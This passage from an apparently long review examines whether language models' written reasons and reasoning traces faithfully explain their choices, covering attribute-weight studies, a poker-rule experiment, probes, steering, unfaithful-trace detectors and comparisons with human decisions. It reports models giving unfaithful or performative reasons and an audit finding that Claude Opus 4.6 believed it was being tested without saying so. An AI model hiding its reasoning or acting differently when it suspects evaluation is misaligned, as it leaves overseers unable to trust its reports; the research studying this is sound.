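The weights predicted 80% of the new choices, compared with 69% for a rule that counted all four attributes equally. The attribute the model named as its reason was the main driver only 61% of the time. The models were not naming attributes at random, since they almost never cited the symmetry of a drug's packaging when the researchers put it in place of the drug's durability.

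The scoring somewhat understates the match. In the fifth of cases where the weights predicted the wrong choice, Freedman and Toni still checked whether the model named the attribute that best supported the predicted option. A reason that supported the model's actual choice would then count as a mismatch. If the models always named an attribute in favour of their choice, the match among correctly predicted choices would be about 76%. Many of the remaining mismatches occurred when the top two attributes contributed almost equally. In a separate analysis based on the models' actual choices, the named attribute differed from the one that contributed most in 42% of such cases, but in only 11% of cases where one attribute was far ahead.

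The researchers also tested the effect of removing attributes in 314 cases where the named attribute and the estimated driver differed. Removing the estimated driver changed the choice in 59% of cases, compared with 36% for the named attribute. Some of these changes were random, since two runs of the same problem in different layouts or samples often disagreed anyway. Even so, the gap suggests that the model's choices were a better guide than its own answer to which attribute's removal would change its decision.

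Each model ran in two settings, one of which let it reason at greater length before answering. Averaged over the three kinds of choice, the results were:

| Model | Choices predicted, without thinking | Choices predicted, with thinking | Driver named, without thinking | Driver named, with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 87% | 86% | 70% | 78% |
| GPT-5-nano | 83% | 80% | 48% | 64% |
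| Qwen3-14B | 83% | 82% | 60% | 69% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 77% | 65% | 56% | 44% |

For three of the four models, thinking raised the accuracy of the stated attribute by 9 to 16 points. Ministral is the exception, but its thinking version is a separately trained model whose choices were also much harder to predict. The improvement is encouraging for simulations that let the model reason first. It could mean that the trace helped the model work out what mattered, or that the model settled on one attribute in the trace and then chose by it. Freedman and Toni compared only the final answers, so their results don't distinguish between these explanations.

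Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, show which factors models leave out of their reasons for recommending a hotel. They had twelve models choose one of five invented hotels for a traveller and give a reason in one or two sentences. They randomly varied seven attributes of the hotels and the order of the list. A guest rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 raised a hotel's chance of selection by 31.6 percentage points, and a price of $249 instead of $129 lowered it by 30.0. To compare attributes, they divided the largest effect each could have by the sum of these effects for all attributes. By this measure, rating accounts for 36% of the total and price for 34%.

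Baig and colleagues ranked the attributes by this share and by how often the reasons mentioned them. The two rankings agreed fairly well, with a rank correlation between .59 and .85 depending on the model. The mismatches were mostly among weaker factors. List position accounted for 4.1% of the influence, but no model mentioned it in more than 0.7% of its reasons. Being listed first was worth about as much as a price cut of $12 a night, and for Gemini 2.0 Flash it raised the chance of selection by about 26 percentage points. The number of reviews was also underrepresented in the reasons relative to its influence. Whether the hotel belonged to a chain accounted for only 2.0% of the influence but appeared in up to 55% of one model's reasons.

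The comparison is rough because it uses how often a model mentions an attribute as a measure of the attribute's stated weight. It fits the results from paired applications, where models usually cited the factors with large effects and left out some with small ones. In a simulation study, the agents' reasons will often correctly identify the main influence on a choice, but they are very weak evidence for ruling out a smaller one, such as the order of the options.

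In some runs, Baig and colleagues also had the model write its reason before its choice, and no attribute's effect on the recommendations changed by more than 0.8 percentage points. Zhang and Zhu's simulated data buyers seem to have written their reasons after choosing. They might not have chosen differently if they had written the reasons first, but the change in order alone would not have made the reasons a better guide to the weights. Zhang and Zhu's log contains both choices and reasons, which is enough for this kind of comparison.

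### A poker rule written into the prompt

Weights can show that a model named the wrong attribute, but not where its reasoning went wrong. Finding that requires a decision with explicit steps. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, used Texas Hold'em poker, in which a player who faces a bet can fold (give up the hand), call (match the bet) or raise (increase it). A simple way to decide is to compare *equity*, the player's chance of winning the pot, with the *pot odds*, the cost of calling divided by the pot after the call. If the pot holds 50 chips and calling costs 10, the pot odds are 10/60 = 0.167, so a call pays off on average if the player wins more than one time in six.

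Wang asks separately whether the agent does what it says it has decided to do and whether that decision follows from the reasoning before it. A single measure of faithfulness would combine these questions.

#### From stated decision to action

To test the first, Wang had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner play 200 hands each. One of the four prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, then a line labelled "DECISION", then the action in a format the poker program could read. The labelled decision and the action disagreed in 0.7% of cases for Haiku, 1.8% for Flash-Lite and 1.4% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's figure covers only the 62% of its responses that contained the label.

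The rates were much higher when a simple program searched the prose for phrases such as "should raise" and took the last one as the decision. By that method, Haiku appeared to contradict itself 26.4% of the time and Flash-Lite 22.0%. Most of these contradictions were the program's errors, because a player thinking through a hand mentions several actions before settling on one. The latest version of the paper limits the claim to this crude method. The result doesn't cast doubt on the hint experiments, which used the model's final answer. Like Young's results, it is a warning for simulation studies that sort agents' reasons by keyword.

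The near-perfect agreement is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because the model writes its decision immediately before the action and only has to repeat a word. A model that had decided before it began to reason would pass just as easily. The result does rule out a simple failure to carry out a stated decision, at least in this format.

#### From reasoning to stated decision

For the second question, a different prompt required the agent to write its estimated equity, the pot odds, the rule and its decision on four labelled lines. The prompt supplied the rule's wording: fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it is more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. The agent was therefore copying the rule from its instructions, although Wang describes it as the agent's own restated rule.

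In one hand, Haiku put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. The threshold for a raise was 0.167 + 0.05 = 0.217, so the rule required a raise. Haiku copied the rule correctly but decided to call, explaining, "Raising is not justified given the hand's marginal strength against multiple opponents." The rule made no exception for marginal hands. Calling was still better than folding, because with the invented pot of 50 chips, a call would gain 0.42 × 50 − 0.58 × 10 = 15.2 chips on average.

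Haiku produced 1,928 decisions with readable labels. Wang compared each with a reference action, calculated by estimating the hand's equity from 500 simulations and applying a similar rule. Haiku's decision differed from the reference in 731 cases, and 653 of these had all four lines. In 38% of the 653, its estimate of equity was off by more than 0.15. Another 29% were close to a threshold. In the remaining 33%, or 218 decisions, Haiku had reasonable numbers and the right rule, but its decision didn't follow from them. An earlier version of the paper put this last share at 65%, so the figure depends on which version is cited.

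Misapplied rules made up only 8% of DeepSeek's errors. That may be because it reasons better, but the setup also gave it an advantage. DeepSeek-Reasoner writes its chain of thought in a separate field before it answers, so it may already have reached a decision when it fills in the labelled lines, and can make them agree with that decision. Consistency among the lines is then weaker evidence of how it decided.

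#### Caution or sensible play?

In 99.5% of its 218 misapplications, Haiku was too passive: it called, checked (passed without betting) or folded when the rule required a raise. Wang argues that if the model were simply bad at comparing numbers, its errors would go in both directions. In Wang's view, cautious phrases such as "marginal strength" override the arithmetic.

The argument depends on how often the rule requires a raise, because raising is the most aggressive action and any departure from it is passive. The rule requires a raise very often. When nobody has bet, calling costs nothing and the pot odds are zero, so the rule requires a raise with any hand that has more than a 5% chance of winning. Random errors would therefore lean heavily towards passive play. The size of the gaps is better evidence for caution. Haiku's stated equity was on average 0.19 above the threshold for a raise,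 which is too far to be explained by misreading close comparisons.

The same feature makes the rule a poor way to play poker, because a good player also considers position, the number of opponents and what their bets reveal about their cards. Wang uses the rule as a fixed reference and doesn't present it as ideal play. Haiku's decision to call with a middling hand against several opponents may well have been sensible, but it didn't follow from the rule on the line above, and a reader who took that line as the basis of the decision would have been wrong. The rule doesn't have to be good for a decision to be checked against it. Wang ran this check only on decisions that differed from the reference action, so the count omits decisions that broke the stated rule but matched the reference.

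Misapplying a rule is also different from hiding a reason. The sentence about marginal strength in Haiku's trace may be a faithful account of why the model called. The trace's argument is invalid, but a careful reader can see where it departs from the rule. This is better for a researcher than the loan decisions, where religion shifted the outcome and most traces showed no sign of it.

Wang then told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, without caveats, and to raise even with a weak-looking hand if the numbers required it. Misapplications fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, so at least half of the original errors were not due to an inability to compare numbers. The new prompt both banned cautious language and demanded the raise, so the result doesn't show that the language caused the errors.

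In other tasks, too, models can reason correctly and then make a final choice that does not follow from that reasoning. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), for example, had models choose repeatedly between options with unknown rewards.

The prompt in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* tells the model to score each option by combining its average reward so far with a bonus for options tried less often, and then to pick the option with the highest score. The researchers checked the scores and the choice separately and found that a model can correctly identify the option the rule favours and still pick another. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that some failures in simple grid worlds also arise from how the agent turns information into action rather than from a lack of information.

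Such tests need a fair standard. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) points out that if a reference policy has more information than the agent, comparing the two can't distinguish an agent that doesn't know something from one that knows it and fails to act. Wang partly avoids this problem in poker by separating wrong estimates of equity from misapplied rules. But an estimate that differs from the simulated equity isn't always a mistake. If the simulation deals the opponents random cards, a player who lowers the estimate after an opponent's large bet is using information that the simulation leaves out.

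In both the bus driver's trace and Haiku's, the model calculates that the gamble is worth more on average but takes the sure sum. In a simulation, the researcher hopes to study that override, and it is valid because the persona has no commitment to maximizing the average. But Haiku made similar overrides without a persona that called for caution, and a change of wording removed half of them. Some of the driver's apparent risk aversion could therefore be the model's own habit. A researcher can check by offering the same gambles with and without the persona, estimating risk aversion in each condition, and attributing only the difference to the driver's circumstances.

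## Measurements and interventions inside the model

Offering the same gambles with and without a persona can show how much of a simulated bus driver's caution comes from the persona, but not what in the model produced that caution. Researchers who have the model's weights can record its activations while it reads the prompt, writes the trace and decides, or change the activations and see whether the choice changes. This evidence doesn't depend on the model's own account of its choices, which is only partly accurate even when the model reports how much each attribute counted.

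Researchers mainly use three tools to study and change what happens inside the model. A *probe* reads a concept from the model's activations, a *sparse autoencoder* splits them into features that people can name, and *steering* changes the activations.

### Probes

Let *h* stand for the activations at one layer and one token. A linear probe multiplies each number in *h* by a weight and adds up the results:

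score = *w* · *h* + *b*

A logistic function then turns the score into a probability, as in the logit model for the commuter's train. The researcher fits the weights *w* to examples with known labels, such as a few hundred prompts about cautious and bold people, and tests the probe on examples not used in training.

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about the label, but not that the model uses it to choose. For example, a model that writes "she" in the driver's trace must represent the driver's sex somewhere, so a probe could probably detect it in every run, even if male and female drivers made identical choices. A probe that fails isn't strong evidence that the information is absent, because it may be there in a form that this kind of probe can't detect.

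What a probe detects also depends on how its training trials are labelled. Fan and colleagues trained a probe for risk-taking on Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model. They varied the prize in a gamble and labelled each trial by whether the model chose the gamble over a sure 50 tokens of play money. Their probe classified 82% of new trials correctly. But the model takes the gamble mainly when the prize is large, so a probe could score well by detecting only the size of the prize. Training the probe on personas that all face the same prize would avoid this problem.

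### Sparse autoencoders

Unlike a probe, which can find only what the researcher has labelled, a sparse autoencoder needs no list of concepts. It is a small network that converts the activations into a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero, then rebuilds the activations from it. Each entry in the list is a *feature*, and many features are active only in contexts that a person can recognize.

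Researchers turned to this method because single neurons often seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread this evidence and that researchers can study neurons directly. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that steering open-weight models with single neurons works about as well as steering them with trained methods. If they are right, researchers may not need the extra network, but someone still has to decide what each neuron represents.

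Fan and colleagues used an autoencoder with 65,536 features that the company Goodfire had trained on layer 50 of the model's 80 layers. Another language model, Claude, named the features after reading the text that activated them. In the lottery, the two most active features concerned probability-based decisions and choosing between given options. These remained the top two when the agents received a risk-taking persona, although the persona lowered the prize at which the agents began to gamble from about 125 tokens to about 20. The most active features described the task but did not show what had changed the choice.

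Some feature names are also hard to connect with the task. One prominent feature in the lottery concerned refusing an unethical request. Fan and colleagues suggest that this feature could prompt social scientists to consider the ethics of gambling, but also that autoencoders may bring up features of little relevance to people. Researchers would need an experiment to determine which suggestion is right.

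### Steering and patching

Steering is such an experiment. With a probe, the researcher adds the probe's direction to the activations while the model runs:

*h*′ = *h* + *λŵ*

Here *ŵ* is the list of weights scaled to length one, and *λ* sets the strength. With an autoencoder, the researcher raises or lowers one feature and rebuilds the activations from the edited features. If the choices change while the prompt stays the same, the direction can influence the decision. It may still have played no part in ordinary runs, because steering can push activations to values they would never reach without it. Fan and colleagues warn that strong steering produces nonsense and can disturb other features.

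Activation patching stays closer to ordinary runs. The researcher records a feature's values under one prompt and inserts them while the model processes another. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test whether a model uses the information that researchers can read from its activations. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct played the dictator game, in which a player splits 100 units of money with a stranger who has no say. It gave away 49.1% on average when the prompt described it as generous and 22.1% when described as selfish.

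Zhang and colleagues picked out the 2,048 features most strongly associated with this difference. Based on the kinds of task that activated them most, they classified 327 as features for quick, associative judgments and 328 as features for explicit step-by-step reasoning. The other 1,393 fitted neither group. Patching the 655 classified features had almost the same effect as patching all 2,048, while patching the other 1,393 barely changed the gifts. About two-thirds of the features that best distinguished generous from selfish runs therefore had little influence on the amount given.

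The effect came mostly from the features for step-by-step reasoning. Under the generous prompt, setting these features to their values from the selfish condition lowered the average gift by 10.3 percentage points, or 38% of the gap between the two personas. Doing the same with the features for quick judgments lowered it by only 1.0 point.

### Answers that a probe can read early

Probes can also show how early a decision becomes predictable. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested two open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mainly requires recall. GPQA-Diamond is harder, with graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics that often take several steps to answer.

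Boppana and colleagues predicted the model's final answer at many points in each trace, using three methods. They trained a probe on the activations, interrupted the model to make it answer immediately, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash read the trace so far and report which final answer, if any, the text already indicated. Ordinary linear probes did little better than chance because no single token reliably carries the answer. Attention probes, which learn which positions in the trace to combine, were successful.

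On the easier questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, while the reader of the trace reached similar accuracy only later. Boppana and colleagues measured this mismatch by comparing how fast the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rose over the trace. A value near zero means the two rose together, so the text revealed the answer about as quickly as the probe could read it from the activations.

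| Model | Easier questions (MMLU-Redux) | Harder questions (GPQA-Diamond) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

Boppana and colleagues conclude that traces are often performative on easy questions and genuine on hard ones. Their results support this well for DeepSeek-R1 but less well for GPT-OSS-120B, whose mismatch on hard questions was still about half as large as on easy ones.

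One easy question was what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe gave the eventual answer more than 90% confidence before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything. The model still began its trace with an attempt to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. On a question about Python, the probe's top answer was at first the one that was correct for an older version of the language. At step 38, the model wrote about the difference between versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer.

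Boppana and colleagues found some evidence that second thoughts like this one reflect real deliberation. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on the easier questions, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. About 2.0% of the steps in those traces expressed a reconsideration, a sudden realization or a change of course, compared with 4.5% in the others. Second thoughts were therefore more common when the model was uncertain, but they also appeared when the probe's confidence stayed high. Their timing relative to shifts in the probe's confidence varied between models and question sets.

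The probe could read the answer earlier in the trace in larger models. In the smallest DeepSeek model, with 1.5 billion parameters, its accuracy began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half. The models that researchers would choose for a realistic simulation may therefore be the ones whose easy decisions depend least on the trace.

The tasks did not include simulated choices. Most simulated choices take few steps, so they are more like the recall questions, but probe results need careful interpretation here. A reader told that the bus driver has little in savings could guess that he will take the sure $27, and a probe might predict the same choice from the activations for "little in savings" before the model has compared the options. Forced answering is better evidence because the model has to choose. A researcher can also check whether the probe is more accurate than a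 predictor that uses only the prompt.

Random sampling also limits the accuracy of any such prediction. If the driver takes the $27 in 82% of runs, a probe at the end of the prompt can predict individual runs correctly at most 82% of the time on average, because the runs differ only in the tokens that the model samples after the prompt.

### A detector of unfaithful traces

An early answer doesn't make the reasons in the trace false. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, October 2026) presents VERITAS, a method that tries to detect unfaithful traces from activations. It uses the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words the activations at a given layer make the model more likely to write later. VERITAS applies the lens to five successive parts of a trace. It compares faithful and unfaithful traces on the same question, selects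 the words that best separate them, and trains a simple classifier on how strongly the activations point towards those words.

Wang and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on faithful and unfaithful traces. Guessing gives 0.5. Across five sets of questions, VERITAS averaged 0.749 with activations from one model and 0.737 with activations from another. The best competing methods reached 0.655 and 0.644.

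These scores measure agreement with labels that were assigned without examining a model's internals. In one collection of 1,016 traces, every prompt contained a misleading hint and every model followed it. A trace counts as faithful if it acknowledges relying on the hint. In the other four sets, expert annotators judged the traces. VERITAS therefore learns to predict the result of a hint test or an expert's judgment, and it shares their limitations, such as missing influences other than the hint.

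Most of the activations also come from a different model than the one that wrote the reasoning. Several models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the traces. Wang and colleagues then fed the finished text to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B and recorded the activations of those two models. VERITAS can therefore pick up subtle properties of the text, but in most cases it cannot detect a computation in the model that wrote the trace if that computation left no mark on the text.

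Much of the signal must be in the text, so a good reader might find it without looking at the model's activations. The language models used as judges in this comparison averaged only about 0.54, but they were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. When Wang and colleagues trained the detector on one of the four expert-labelled sets and tested it on another, it kept 88–90% of its balanced accuracy, falling from about 0.72 to about 0.64 and losing more than a third of its advantage over guessing. The lens is also noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that recovers the intermediate concepts in a model's reasoning more reliably.

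The main obstacle for a simulation is getting training labels. Nobody has a set of simulated bus drivers' reasoning traces that are known to be faithful or unfaithful, and experts who read such traces would be judging whether the reasons sound right rather than whether they explain the decisions.

### Steering in economic games

Fan and colleagues compared steering with prompting in the lottery. The table gives the approximate prize at which the agents switched to the gamble. A switch above 100 tokens indicates caution.

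| Condition | Prize at the switch (tokens) |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 125 |
| Persona described as "barely risky" | No effect |
| Persona described as "slightly risky" | 20–25 |
| Instruction to reason step by step | 140 |
| Worked examples with reasoning | 97–101 |
| Two risk features raised moderately | From 75 |
| The same features raised further | 65–70 |
| Probe direction | Adjustable from 30 to 200 |

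Small changes in the persona's wording made the difference between no effect and extreme risk-taking. Steering gave much finer control, and steering with the probe direction placed the switch within about 2 tokens of the target on average. Asking the agents to reason step by step made them more cautious than they were with no intervention. In this game, a simulation that collects reasons therefore measures somewhat different preferences from one that doesn't.

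Prompting did better than steering in other tests. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split of 100 tokens, and the agent either accepts it or rejects it, leaving both players with nothing. Worked examples with reasoning moved the smallest offer the agent would accept gradually between about 10 and 40 tokens, depending on how many of the examples ended in acceptance. The probe moved it between 30 and 60. In a test of creative uses for a brick, an instruction to reason step by step raised the average score by 1.52 points, while increasing three creativity features lowered it by 0.23. Fan and colleagues accept that good prompting narrows steering's advantage in controlling behaviour, but argue that prompting reveals less about the mechanism.

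The interpretation of a steering result depends on how the researcher labels the direction. Fan and colleagues labelled accepted offers as high altruism. But a player who cares only about money would also accept any positive offer, because refusing it pays nothing. Their "altruism" direction could just as well represent taking whatever money is available.

Zhang and colleagues combined the features that separated generous from selfish runs into one steering direction, then applied it to games they hadn't used to find it. In the trust game, the model sent the other player an average of 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% when steered towards generosity and 2.8% when steered towards selfishness. The same direction hardly changed the model's answers to three arithmetic puzzles, so it didn't simply make the model write larger numbers.

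This is good evidence that the games share an internal cause, but generosity may be the wrong name for it. In the ultimatum game, steering towards "generosity" raised both the offers the model made and the smallest offer it would accept. Generosity would not explain the higher minimum, but a preference for equal splits would explain both changes. Consistent with this, many of the features that Zhang and colleagues classed as fairness-related promote words like "split" and "equal". Fan and colleagues' "altruism" direction instead makes a model accept lower offers, so an agent could sincerely be "altruistic" by one group's measure but not by the other's.

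### One cause for the choice and the reasons

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, studied how steering affects a model's explanations as well as its choices. They had Qwen 2.5-7B answer 50 moral dilemmas under instructions to be altruistic and under instructions to be selfish. They averaged the activations for each kind of answer and took the difference between the averages as a *persona vector*, which points from selfish towards altruistic answers. They then added multiples of this vector to the model's activations while it played economic games, each time asking for a decision and a short justification.

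In the dictator game, the model gave $15 of its $100 without steering and up to $55 when Sun and Zhang added three times the vector. Its use of the word "kind" also rose, from 0.02 to 1.1 times per response. When they subtracted three times the vector, "kind" disappeared and "utility" rose from 0.2 to 1.5 uses per response. The prompt was the same throughout, so a single change to the activations altered both the gift and the reasons given for it.

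A common cause of this kind makes reasons and decisions agree even if the reasons do nothing. Suppose an internal trait is strong in half of all runs and weak in the other half. When it is strong, the model writes about kindness 90% of the time and, independently, makes a large gift 90% of the time. When it is weak, each happens 10% of the time. Among the runs that mention kindness, 90% have the strong trait, so the share with a large gift is

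0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

Among the runs that don't mention kindness, the share is 0.18, which is 64 percentage points lower than among the runs that do. Deleting every mention of kindness in this example would leave the gifts unchanged, but a researcher who read the traces might well conclude that kindness motivated the gifts.

Xie and colleagues relied on this kind of agreement when they compared their GPT-4 agents' transfers with the stated reasoning. The agents would pass that check if one disposition produced both the generous talk and the generous transfers, even if the talk had no effect on the transfers. The stated reason may still be true, since "I want to be kind" could fairly describe the disposition that increased the transfer.

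Sun and Zhang steered the model throughout its response, so their results don't show that the written reasons had no effect either. Any reasoning that came before the amount could have influenced it. Editing the trace without otherwise changing the activations would test that. A researcher could also steer the model only while it writes its reasons, then give it the text in a new run without steering and let it decide. The new run is needed because the stored activations from the first would otherwise carry the steering into the decision. If the gift stayed high, the text would be enough to raise it, but if the gift fell back to $15, the vector must have acted mainly outside the text.

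In other experiments, steering affected the model's language and its choices differently. Sun and Zhang built a steering vector for forgiveness and applied it in trust games in which the other player had already betrayed the model. With stronger steering, a judge model rated the responses as more forgiving, but the model sent less money. It wrote about rebuilding confidence through small, careful steps and sent around $30. Its reasons fit its choice, but a study that scored only their tone would have got the direction of the effect on the money sent wrong. In another game, the model could compensate a player it had harmed. Strong steering towards altruism tripled the altruism ratings but raised the payment by only half.

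They also built a vector for what the model expects of others. It changed the model's predictions of other players' generosity more than the altruism vector did, so the two are at least partly distinct. This could help interpret trust games, in which a player may send money out of generosity or because they expect a return. An agent may give either motive in its trace, and steering with each vector separately would show which motive has more influence on the amount sent.

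### Closed models and translated activations

All these experiments read or changed activations in models with public weights. Most researchers who run a simulation on GPT or Claude receive only text, so they can't repeat these experiments on those models. An open model is a poor substitute unless it behaves the same way. In the dictator game without a persona, Llama-3.1-8B gave away 46.4% and Qwen 2.5-7B gave away 15%, though the prompts differed somewhat. An explanation of one model's gifts may not apply to the other's, let alone a closed model's.

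Developers can examine their own models, and have more reason to as traces become less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team at Anthropic used to aim for a full account of the mechanisms inside neural networks. Over the past year it has turned towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including tools that inspect activations for problems that a model's outputs and written reasoning don't reveal. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar move away from full reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

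One such tool, the natural language autoencoder, translates activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced it. One copy of the model writes a description of an activation, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. A simulated participant could likewise treat a trust game as a test of good behaviour while its trace discusses the persona's savings.

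But the reward doesn't require the descriptions to be true, and some of them aren't. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that they include false claims about the input at a rate that doesn't fall with training. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that standard training makes the descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but also adds unsupported details. A modified training method reduced this problem. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested, among other things, whether the descriptions reveal that a hint misled the model. Performance on all their tests improved early in training, but performance on some got worse with longer training. A researcher who reads in such a description that the bus driver's sex mattered would still have to change the persona's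 sex and see whether the choice changed.

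## Comparisons with human choices and human reasons

Even a faithful trace explains only the model's decision, and real bus drivers may decide differently. Researchers have looked for such differences in the choices models make after writing a trace and in the reasons they write.

### Traces and expected value

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, used 9,831 choices between gambles, each answered by at least 15 people. They had models predict what a participant would choose, with and without a trace, and compared the predictions with people's actual choices and with a rule that always picks the option with the higher expected value.

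| Model | Correlation with the rule, no trace | Correlation with the rule, trace | Correlation with people, no trace | Correlation with people, trace | Squared error against people, no trace | Squared error against people, trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.199 | 0.164 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.137 | 0.160 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.114 | 0.163 |
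| Llama-3-8B | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.128 | 0.197 |

People's choices followed the rule only loosely, with a correlation of 0.48. GPT-4o's predictions followed it even less when the model answered immediately, but almost perfectly when it wrote a trace first. When GPT-4o wrote a trace and then made the choice itself, as a simulated participant does, its choices had a correlation of 0.90 with the rule.

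Traces raised the correlation between predictions and people's choices for all four models, because people lean towards the higher expected value and the models' immediate answers were erratic. But the squared error grew for three of the four. With a trace, the models gave the same answer almost every time, whereas people disagree with one another. Suppose 60% of people take the gamble over the $27, and a model without a trace takes it in half its runs. Its prediction is off by 10 percentage points, a squared error of 0.01. If the model writes a trace, calculates the gamble's expected value as $31.70 and gambles in every run, it agrees with the majority but is off by 40 points, a squared error of 0.16.

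An immediate answer doesn't necessarily come from a more human process. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of choice to GPT-4-Turbo's immediate answers. The best fit was a mixture in which the model sometimes weighted each prize by its probability and sometimes ignored the probabilities. Without the probabilities, the gamble would be valued at (25 + 92)/2 = $58.50, so both procedures favour the gamble, and we can't tell from the choice alone which one the model used.

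Adding demographic profiles to the prompt did not change the overall pattern. A model like GPT-4o might therefore have the bus driver take the gamble regardless of the savings described in the prompt. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, its answers were less rational and closer to people's actual choices.

Readers may not notice the problem, because people also overestimate how rational others are. In a second task, people and models saw which set of objects someone had chosen and inferred what that person liked. When GPT-4o wrote a trace, its inferences correlated at 0.97 with people's, and both assumed that the chooser had acted rationally. A trace that works through the averages can therefore seem sensible to readers and still lead to a choice that many people wouldn't make.

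Models trained to reason follow the rule even more closely. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave the same gambles to 20 models and 360 people in the United States. The choices of the leading reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, correlated between 0.86 and 1 with the expected-value rule, while those of the leading chat models stayed below 0.5. People's choices correlated only 0.14 with the rule, probably because gambles of this kind draw people away from it. No leading model's choices correlated more than 0.42 with people's, and the reasoning models were further from people than the chat models were. Among related open models, the version trained for mathematical reasoning was consistently closer to the rule.

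Changing the order of the options, or presenting gains as losses, had much less effect on people and reasoning models than on chat models. Training a model to reason may therefore remove artefacts such as a preference for the first option, but also the departures from expected value that a simulation is supposed to reproduce. The experiment used only three basic pairs of gambles, so the exact correlations may not hold for others.

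Ge and colleagues also varied the explanation the prompt requested. A one-sentence justification moved most chat models towards the rule, but a longer mathematical one often moved them back. More than half of the reasoning models hardly changed. The researchers did not control whether a model explained itself before or after choosing, so the written words may not have caused these shifts.

### Where a trace helps, hurts or changes nothing

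Gambles have an obvious calculation that a trace can carry out. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) tested a wider range of decisions by repeating nine experiments from operations management, in which people order stock, bid in auctions or forecast demand. They added "Explain your reasoning process first" to the prompts for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and measured how far its distribution of answers was from the human one. The traces brought the distributions closer in five experiments but not in the other four.

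One of the five was a game in which a shop orders widgets for 25 days without knowing the demand. People order more when they finance the stock themselves than when customers finance it. Without a trace, the model ordered an average of 9.20 widgets a day when it financed the stock and 7.93 when customers did. With a trace, these averages rose to 9.96 and 9.51, closer to the human level. But the gap between them, which the experiment was designed to detect, shrank from 1.26 widgets to 0.45. A researcher studying how much people order would prefer the version with traces, but one studying how financing affects orders might not.

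Traces mostly shifted the average answer and did little to reproduce the spread of human answers. Zhang and colleagues had another model score the traces for several habits, including citing uncertainty to justify the same action round after round. In many of the experiments, runs that showed more of this habit were further from the human data. People tend to react to yesterday's sales or a lost auction, even when reacting doesn't improve their results, and a model that reasons its way to a steady policy doesn't reproduce those reactions. The link between the habit and the poorer match is only a correlation, and the stated justification may have followed from the steady choices instead of causing them.

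To test which parts of a trace mattered, Zhang and colleagues replaced one stage at a time, such as the analysis of demand, with a statement that the information was unknown, and had the model decide again. In the experiments where traces had helped, many single stages made the match worse or had no clear effect, and the benefit seemed to come from the whole chain. Some stages did help in the experiments where traces had not. Human-like final choices therefore don't show that each reason in a trace is human-like. One weakness of the test is that telling a model that demand is unknown adds new information as well as removing the old.

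In a third setting, reasoning changed very little. *What Would GPT Click* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) compared GPT models with 3,431 people across 12 studies. Participants saw an image of a website, app or diagram and clicked where they would go to complete a task. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before answering, picked the most popular spot in 71% of the tasks, but its distribution of clicks differed significantly from the human one in 53%. Switching on reasoning in GPT-5.2 made no significant difference to any measure of the clicks. In these runs, the prompt described the whole sample and the model estimated how many people would click each spot, so it was reasoning about a group rather than an individual. When GPT-4.1 simulated the participants one by one, it chose an average of 1.16 different spots per task, compared with 9.00 for people. Kuric and colleagues work with a company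 that sells tools for testing designs on real users, which gives them a commercial interest in the result.

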